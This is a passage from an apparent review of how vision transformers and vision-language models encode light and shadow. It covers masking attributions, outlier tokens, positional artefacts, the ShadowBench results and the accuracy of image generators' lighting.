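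To check what these features depend on, they hid random parts of the image and measured the feature's strength each time, using 8,000 runs for each explanation. The importance of position i is

Γ_i = average of f(x ⊙ m) over masks with m_i = 1

Here x is the image, f is the strength of the feature, and m is a mask that is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is hidden. If hiding the rabbit weakens the feature, the average is higher for masks that leave the rabbit visible, so the rabbit appears bright on this second map. The masking map did mark the rabbit, although the heat map of activity had marked the background.

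The dependence on the animal is well supported, but the "not the object" part is less certain. On the rabbit's patches, more specific features for ears and fur may fill the SAE's eight or so slots, leaving no room for a general "rabbit in this picture" feature. That feature would then look as if it meant "not the rabbit". Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence for a category over the background helps when something covers part of the object.

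A feature for light could easily behave in the same way. It might be active on the walls a lamp lights but not on the lamp, or on a lit floor only when a shadow also falls on it. Comparing the activity map with a masking map would reveal this. The masking map should include the object that blocks the light if the feature truly represents cast shadows, but little besides the dark patch if it represents darkness.

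Masking an image by multiplying pixels by zero turns them black, so every mask adds dark regions with sharp edges. That hardly matters for a rabbit feature, but it could activate the shadow feature being studied. Filling the hidden areas with the average colour of their surroundings would be safer.

### High-norm tokens

The outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues discovered have such large activations that they can cause another kind of false bright spot. In DINOv2 they made up 2.37% of patch tokens, appeared from about layer 15 of 40 and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. OpenCLIP and DeiT III had them even in their base-size models.

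Outlier tokens can make texture maps especially misleading. A linear classifier identified the whole image's texture category correctly 84.9% of the time from one outlier token, compared with 63.1% from an ordinary token. An outlier on a blank wall may therefore encode the texture of a woven basket on the other side of the image, and the map would mark the wall as woven.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that the outliers' positions mean little. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer seemed to drive the formation of the outliers. The researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to positions of their choice and set the neuron to zero elsewhere. The outliers moved to those positions, so the researchers could arrange them in the shape of a heart.

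Darcet and colleagues' remedy requires training a model with register tokens from the start. Jiang and colleagues instead clean up a finished model by adding one token, filled with zeros, and moving the outliers there. In DINOv2, a linear probe on the added token classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original outliers, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image. Segmentation scores rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. When they instead deleted the activations of the neurons that produce the outliers in OpenCLIP, its accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the model evidently depends on the information in those activations but not on its location.

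Researchers disagree about what the outliers contain. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the two kinds of token in small DINOv2 models. A vision-language model described the outliers' features mostly as texture and background, and the register features as objects and other high-level content. The researchers propose that outliers are a "texture sink". But they defined outliers as the 2.37% of tokens with the largest activations, and used a smaller model than those in which Darcet and colleagues found outliers. Every model has a top 2.37%, so these tokens may not be outliers in the original sense. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also uses a fixed share, the top 2% in each model. Another problem is that the descriptions came from image patches at the tokens' own positions.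 If outliers lie on plain backgrounds, those patches will show background and texture whatever the tokens contain.

Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active SAE features from each kind of token. The similarity of the network's final patch tokens to their original values fell by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for outliers. Removing the five least active register features reduced the similarity almost as much (47.05%), so the result is weak evidence about what the features mean. It suggests that the patch tokens depend heavily on the registers, a dependence that no heat map shows.

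### Patterns that come from position

Register tokens don't remove every artefact. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern in DINOv2's feature maps that remained weakly visible in models with registers. An input of zeros produced much the same pattern as real photographs, and in a video the pattern stayed in place while the scene changed. It occurred in both small and large models, but was absent from a DINOv2 model trained without position codes.

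They describe the output of a vision transformer as a sum:

output ≈ f(image) + g(position) + h(image, position)

The first term describes the image alone, the second is the fixed pattern, and the third covers interactions between the two. To separate them, the researchers compared many crops and flips of the same image, in which the content moves but the fixed pattern doesn't. They used a coefficient from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (complete dependence) to measure how much the features depended on position. After the separation, the coefficient fell from 0.44 to 0.22 in DINOv2 and from an already low 0.11 to 0.08 in CLIP.

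Some of these patterns could be mistaken for light. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict smooth ramps across an image, running left to right, top to bottom, diagonally or outwards from the centre. They used 100 microscope images of uniform materials, which have no preferred direction. Probes using all of DINOv2's output channels explained at least 80% of the variation in the ramps. A few individual channels were almost pure ramps whatever the image showed. On a heat map, a diagonal ramp looks like light coming from a corner, and one running outwards from the centre looks like a lamp in the middle of the room.

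DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder had the same problem, while DeiT, CLIP and EVA02 had much less of it. Unlike DINOv2, DINOv3 encodes relative position within each attention layer. Its channels became more positional in deeper layers.

The next table shows how much cleaning up feature maps can matter. It tests LOST, a program that uses a model's features to find objects without labels. Each score is the percentage of photographs in the VOC 2007 dataset in which LOST located an object correctly.

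| Model | Remedy | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | trained registers | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DeiT III, base | trained registers | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP, base | trained registers | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2, base | removing position patterns | 30.8 | 58.0 |
| DINOv2 with registers, base | removing position patterns | 38.0 | 56.1 |

The first three rows come from Darcet and colleagues. The last two come from Yang and colleagues, who used different models and a slightly different version of the method, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The last row shows that a model with registers can still improve a lot. However, cleaner maps of objects are not necessarily better maps of light. For example, subtracting the average map over many photographs would remove the position pattern along with any real gradient that most photographs share, such as a bright sky at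 the top.

Flipping the image is a more cautious check. If a researcher mirrors the photograph, makes a new map and mirrors that map back, a map of the shadow should match the original, while a left-to-right ramp will point the other way. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that averaging over flips and rotations has reduced position patterns in earlier work, but not symmetrical ones. A false lamp in the middle of the picture would therefore remain after averaging.

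### Randomising the model's weights

A map can also follow the image so closely that it reveals nothing about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for this in saliency maps, which show which pixels a model's output is sensitive to. The test is to replace the trained weights with random ones and make the map again. The weights can be replaced all at once, progressively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time while the others stay trained. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network has learned.

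The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights. Such maps can still look sensible. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an edge detector traces the objects in a picture, though its output has no connection to the model's decision.

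The test has its own weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the task. On images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the test.

To apply the randomisation test to concept maps, the researcher has to fit a new shadow vector, or train a new SAE, on the randomised network's activations. A shadow vector fitted to the trained DINOv2 points in an arbitrary direction in a randomised copy, because the copy's activations are arranged differently. The old vector would almost certainly give a different map there, so passing the test would mean nothing.

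An untrained network still preserves information about brightness and position, so its concept map may match the shadows in an image surprisingly well. If the trained model's map matches them better, the improvement comes from training, but training may have improved how the model represents objects and surfaces rather than light.

### Comparing a shadow map with plain darkness

An even simpler baseline needs no network at all. Suppose a shadow covers 80 patches of an image, and the concept map marks 100 patches, 60 of which are in the shadow. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 patches, so

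IoU = 60/120 = 0.50

That would be a respectable score for an object. Now suppose a program simply marks the darkest patches. It marks 90, of which 50 are in the shadow, and the union is again 120:

IoU = 50/120 = 0.42

The researcher can credit the concept map only with the difference of 0.08, or ten patches. The researcher should choose both thresholds on other images, because a badly chosen darkness threshold would make the concept look better than it is. The difference also has to be consistent across many scenes.

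Comparing the two maps patch by patch also helps explain their scores. Both maps mark 40 patches outside the shadow. If these are the same 40 patches of a black sofa, the concept map is probably following darkness too. The darkness threshold misses 30 shadow patches, perhaps where the shadow crosses a white rug. The concept map must find at least 10 of these to reach its total of 60 shadow patches, and could find all 30. The more of these it finds, the harder it is to explain the map by brightness.

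A feature with a low score may still be related to shadows. In Fel and colleagues' study, the 50 features that mattered most for segmentation were all active along outlines and boundaries, and a shadow feature might be too. If a shadow is a rectangle of 10 by 8 patches, its border contains 32 patches. A feature that marked exactly those would have an IoU of 32/80 = 0.40, slightly below the darkness threshold, even though every patch it marked was in the shadow. Scoring the map against the shadow's border as well as its whole area would identify such a feature.

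A dark area painted on the floor can serve as a control for a shadow vector, and it is also the most direct counter-test for the vector's map. In a renderer, the researcher can darken the floor's albedo where the shadow falls, then remove the object that cast the shadow and light the floor evenly. With the right albedo, the pixels in that region stay the same, so a darkness threshold marks the same number of them as before. Suppose the concept map marked 60 of the 80 patches (75%) when they were in shadow and marks 56 of them (70%) when they are painted. Only five percentage points of its response then depend on the region being a shadow. The scene should leave no room for an object just outside the frame, because a model could reasonably mistake the paint for that object's shadow.

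## Whether models use what they encode about light

One way to test whether a model uses what it encodes about light is to give it a task it can do only by taking the light into account. Morita, Kitada and colleagues tested vision-language models this way in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, using the ShadowBench benchmark.

### Three versions of each scene

The scenes come from a dataset with two photographs of each place, one before and one after somebody put an object there. Dividing the second photograph by the first shows how much the object's shadow darkens each pixel. Inside the shadow, its opacity is

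α = 1 − luminance(I_with / I_without)

If the brightness of a patch of floor drops from 0.60 to 0.24 when the object is added, the ratio is 0.4 and the shadow's opacity, α, is 0.6. Multiplying the photograph without the object by 1 − α restores the shadow.

Morita and colleagues used this to make three versions of each scene. The first shows the object with its true shadow, and the second shows it without a shadow. In the third, they mirrored the object and its shadow but not the background, so the shadow fits the object's shading but contradicts the light in the rest of the scene. They started with 2,715 scenes and kept 458 after an automatic check and a review by three annotators.

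There are three tasks:

- Reading: name the direction of a visible shadow, choosing from two, three or five options.
- Inference: name the direction in which a removed shadow would fall (left, down or right).
- Validity: judge whether a shadow fits the scene, either for one image at a time or by choosing between the true and mirrored versions.

The score is balanced accuracy, meaning the percentage correct is calculated separately for each possible answer, then averaged. A model that always answers "right" scores 33.3% on inference, no matter how many shadows fall to the right. The researchers tested 19 open models with 2 to 78 billion parameters and two proprietary ones, which they accessed in June 2026. The human scores come from three students, on 80 scenes per task.

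| Observer | Reading, 2 options (%) | Reading, 3 options (%) | Reading, 5 options (%) | Inference (%) | Validity, pair (%) | Validity, one image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6 | 93.2 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.4 | 88.6 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.1 | 81.7 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.0 | 86.8 | 67.4 | 42.0 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
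| Gemma-4-26B | 88.2 | 86.6 | 57.3 | 43.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0 | 66.7 | 44.1 | 33.5 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When given three answer options, Gemini-3.1-pro interprets visible shadows nearly as well as people do. Removing the shadow lowers its score by 38 points, while people's scores fall by less than 8.

Even with the shadow in view, the models give only rough answers. Their scores fall more than people's as the number of options grows. In a small additional test, five models had to give the direction of a visible shadow as an hour on a clock face. The best model chose the correct hour 31% of the time and came within one hour 44% of the time, compared with 8.3% and 25% for guessing.

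The models are sensitive to whether an object has a shadow. The open models averaged 80% when choosing between the true image and one with no shadow, compared with 51% when both images had a shadow and only its direction differed. Part of the 80% could come from a bias toward the more complete picture.

### A fixed answer can hide information

Most of the low scores come from models that give nearly the same answer every time. On the inference task, 14 of the 19 open models chose the same direction for at least 80% of scenes. Gemma-4-26B answered "right" for 84% of scenes, so it got 93% of the rightward shadows correct but 28% of the downward ones and 10% of the leftward ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average inference score by 0.4 points, and shuffling the order of the options did not change it.

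On the paired validity task, 11 of the 19 open models chose the same side at least 90% of the time. Morita and colleagues showed every pair twice, with the true image once on each side, so a model that always picks one side never gets both presentations right. Random guessing would get both right for 25% of pairs, but the median model did so for only 4.85%. The researchers conclude that the fixed answers don't depend on the image and don't mask any sensitivity to it.

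This doesn't follow. Suppose a model adds 3 to the score of whichever image is on side B and 1 to the score of whichever image is correct. Side B then leads by 4 when it holds the correct image and by 2 when it doesn't. The model always answers B, so it never gets both presentations right, but the size of the lead always identifies the correct image. The probabilities a model assigns to the two answers would reveal such a lead, but the paper reports only the answers.

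The published scores suggest that some models are weakly sensitive to the shadow's direction. Gemma-4-12B scored 56.0% on the pairs and got both presentations right for 29.2% of them, which implies that it got both wrong for only 17.2%. That is about 134 pairs with both right and 79 with both wrong, a difference that would be very unlikely if the model were insensitive to the shadow's direction. GPT-5 and two of the largest open models show similar imbalances. The paper says that only Gemini-3.1-pro exceeds chance on validity and that every open model stays within 3 points of 50%, but its own table doesn't support either statement.

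Mirroring the object as well as the shadow could have made the task unfairly hard, so another version of the test rotated only the shadow. The open models scored 64.0% on that version, but a rotated shadow often has a shape that the object could not cast under any light. When an image editor redrew the rotated shadows and annotators kept only the 98 cleanest results, the score dropped to 52.3%.

### Letting an image editor draw the shadow

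In the most informative experiment, the vision-language model receives the scene without the shadow and writes an instruction to add one, without specifying a direction. The image editor FLUX.1 Kontext then draws the shadow. Finally, the vision-language model reads the direction from the edited picture, which is the task it does well.

The average inference score over the 19 open models rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and every model improved. The models that were best at reading gained the most, and Gemma-4-31B rose from 42.0% to 79.7%. On validity, where the model compared the editor's shadow with the two candidate images, the average score rose from 51.4% to 73.5%.

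The improvement might come from splitting the problem into two steps, whatever the editor draws. To test this, the researchers varied the source of the direction for ten of the models:

| Source of the shadow's direction | Agreement with the true direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 30.7 |
| The true direction | 67.9 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 65.0 |

The two steps evidently don't help without a good direction. The paper treats 67.9% as the ceiling, but this is the ten models' ordinary score for reading the true shadow, and four of them read the editor's shadows more accurately than the real ones, possibly because FLUX.1 Kontext draws bolder shadows. The gap of 2.9 points therefore understates the editor's mistakes. Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate of the ten, scored 86.8% with real shadows and 79.7% with the editor's.

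For a more direct measure, three people looked at the edited pictures without knowing the correct answers. They judged that FLUX.1 Kontext placed the shadow in the correct direction, out of three, in 85.9% of scenes, about as often as people infer it themselves. Three other image editors scored 61.0% to 79.0%, also far above chance, when Gemma-4-31B classified the shadow directions.

These results are stronger evidence than a probe can provide. The editor has to extract the light's direction from the scene and act on it without labelled directions, so it uses what it encodes about light, at least in this coarse form.

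### Missing from the model, or present and unused

Morita and colleagues conclude that image generators have knowledge of shadow direction that vision-language models lack. Their experiment shows that the photographs contain enough information, but it can't show where in a vision-language model that information is lost, because neither the paper nor its appendix includes a probe of the models' activations.

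In a typical vision-language model, a component called the projector converts the image encoder's activations into a form that the language model accepts. The encoder might never extract the light's direction, the projector might discard it, or it might reach the language model's last layer without affecting the answer. Any of these faults would lead to the same chance-level score.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities for properties of street scenes. They used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. They then trained linear probes on every layer of the encoder, projector and language model in five small vision-language models, one of them in two versions.

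An object's presence was easy to decode from the middle of the encoder to the last layer of the language model. Orientation (whether an object faced left or right) had no direction of its own in any model's activations, although at short range the encoder's spatial layout sometimes preserved it indirectly. Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a perceptual failure if the probe also fails and a cognitive failure if the probe succeeds, and they found both kinds. A perceptual failure in this sense shows only that the information could not be decoded linearly.

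One example of a cognitive failure involves the direction of movement in videos. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) found that a linear probe could identify the direction, out of four, with 99.8% accuracy from the encoder's output and 96.5% accuracy after the projector. The language model still failed to report it.

Neither study tested lighting, but together they show that a model's wrong answer about a direction is poor evidence that its encoder lacks information about that direction. Some encoders do contain information about shadows, since probes can match a visible shadow to its object. Inferring an absent shadow is harder, because the model has to work out the light's direction from other shadows, the sky and the shading on objects.

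An experiment could now settle this. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) probes all 32 encoder blocks, the projector and all 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-VL, which is from a model family included in ShadowBench. It studies construction-site hazards using 355 image pairs and keeps both images of a pair on the same side of the split. The same probes could predict the direction of the missing shadow from ShadowBench's shadow-free images. Chance-level results in every part would support the explanation that the knowledge is missing, at least in linear form. Good results up to the last layer would mean that the language model encodes the direction but doesn't use it.

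The design would need two changes. The construction-site probes average activations over all positions, which could blur the cues that indicate direction, so it would be better to probe the tokens around the object. Researchers should also probe the tokens that follow the question. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) explains, image tokens usually come before the question and can't draw information from it. A model might work out where a shadow would fall only after it processes the question, in which case the image tokens would never contain the answer. Rendered scenes could supply extra training data, because 458 photographs are few for a probe with thousands of weights.

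*LAMP* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored no better than guessing on ShadowBench's inference task, to identify light sources in rendered rooms. The share of cases in which it located the main source to within half a metre rose from 0% to 70.6%, though the original 0% may partly reflect the unfamiliar demand for 3D coordinates. The improvement shows that the architecture can do the task, but training could have either added the missing knowledge or taught the model to report what it already encoded. Training only the language model, with the encoder and projector frozen, would help separate these two explanations, because any improvement would have to rely on information that the encoder and projector already passed to the language model.

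Even if a probe succeeded at the last layer, researchers would not know whether the code it found can influence the answer. To find out, they would have to edit that code, as Chen and colleagues did with depth, and check whether "left" changes to "right".

### How accurately generators place light

Choosing among three directions is a lenient test of an image generator. In ShadowBench, "down" covers a range of 90 degrees, so a shadow can fall at a clearly wrong angle and still count as correct. Stricter tests have found many errors.

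In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues examined an earlier generation of models, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3. They trained a classifier on pixels to tell generated images from real ones, then kept only the images it got wrong or couldn't classify with confidence. This removed pictures with obvious flaws in colour or fine detail. They then trained three more classifiers that never received the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and shadows, another received line segments, and the third received a map of the scene's perspective.

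These classifiers reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.97. On a mixed set of indoor and outdoor images, a classifier given only the outlines of objects and shadows reached 0.80, while the pixel classifier did no better than chance. So the generated scenes differed from real ones in their geometry, but not necessarily because their shadows were wrong. The outlines also show which objects are present and how they are arranged, and generated scenes may be unusual in those respects too. Heat maps for selected examples did highlight shadows that pointed in inconsistent directions.

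In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) measured the error in light direction, in degrees, for 16 generators released over four years. In the multi-light photographs from the relighting tests, they covered the grey ball that records the light with a flat grey disc. They then asked each generator to paint a matte sphere there and estimated the light's direction from the sphere's shading. The median error ranged from 11.4 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.8 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

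The best score may be close to the limit of the method, because even on photographs of the real balls, the estimate from shading differed from the researchers' reference direction by a median of 9.35 degrees. The weaker generators' errors are too large to come from the method alone. Accuracy didn't improve with newer or larger models. FLUX.1 Fill dates from November 2024.

The generators tended to light the sphere from the front. Excluding the three worst models, the median error was about 12 degrees for light from the front and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. This bias resembles the fixed answers of the vision-language models but is much milder, because the generated light followed the real light from side to side, though not far enough.

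Giroux and colleagues also had the generators paint two spheres in different places, to check whether they vary the light across a room. For 12 of the 16 generators, the median error in the change in light direction between the spheres was within 5 degrees. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do more than match a sphere to its immediate surroundings. However, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which they describe as largely ignoring the variation, was off by only 7.3 degrees. The true change must usually be small in these photographs, so the test can't distinguish the models well.

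### Switching on a real lamp

Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) tested whole scenes instead of a single sphere in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* They put a lamp with a round bulb in various indoor scenes and took about 1,000 pairs of photographs, one with the lamp off and one with it on. They then gave six image-editing models one photograph from each pair and asked them to switch the lamp on or off.

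To compare an edit with the real photograph, the researchers divide the lamp-on image by the lamp-off image. On a matte surface the albedo cancels:

I_on / I_off = (A × S_on) / (A × S_off) = S_on / S_off

The ratio therefore depends only on the change in shading. An editor can't infer how bright the bulb is, so the researchers standardise the ratios by subtracting the median and dividing by the typical distance from it. If the true ratios at five points are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, the median is 3 and the typical distance is 2, which gives −1, −0.5, 0, 1 and 3. An editor that makes the lamp twice as bright but puts its light in the right places produces 1, 3, 5, 9 and 17. These standardise to the same values, so its error is zero.

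The table gives each editor's average error over the 80% of images on which it did best. The last two columns come from a separate test in which two vision-language models chose whether the real lamp-on photograph or the edited one had more realistic lighting.

| Editor | Error, switching on | Error, switching off | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real photo (%) | GPT-5.5 chose the real photo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
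| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 0.77 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 0.98 | 65.4 | 73.3 |
| Flux 2 Max | 1.57 | 1.30 | 24.6 | 28.0 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 1.75 | 2.14 | 60.3 | 66.6 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.89 | 65.9 | 67.6 |

Küchler and colleagues call the best editors remarkably consistent with real physics. The scores rank the editors clearly but are hard to interpret on their own, because an error of 0.81 still means the average point is off by about four fifths of the typical variation. The scores also don't show how much of the editors' success comes from getting the shadows right. A useful baseline for that would be a simple program that makes the lamp's light fade with distance but draws no shadows.

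All six editors did worst where the lamp's light was weakest, usually far from the lamp or after several reflections. Some editors also made visible mistakes with shadows. When switching the lamp off, Flux 2 Max left a staircase's shadows in place even though the light that caused them was gone. In another scene, Qwen-Image-Edit altered a highlight and some chair shadows that came from other lights.

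The vision-language models judged these edits poorly. Both models preferred Flux 2 Max's version to the real photograph about three times out of four, although Flux 2 Max's measured error was nearly twice that of Nano Banana Pro. They may have been responding to exposure or colour, which the error measure excludes by design. Other benchmarks also use vision-language models to score lighting. One of these benchmarks, PICABench, ranks GPT Image 1.5 first in most categories, but GPT Image 1.5 had the largest error here for switching the lamp on.
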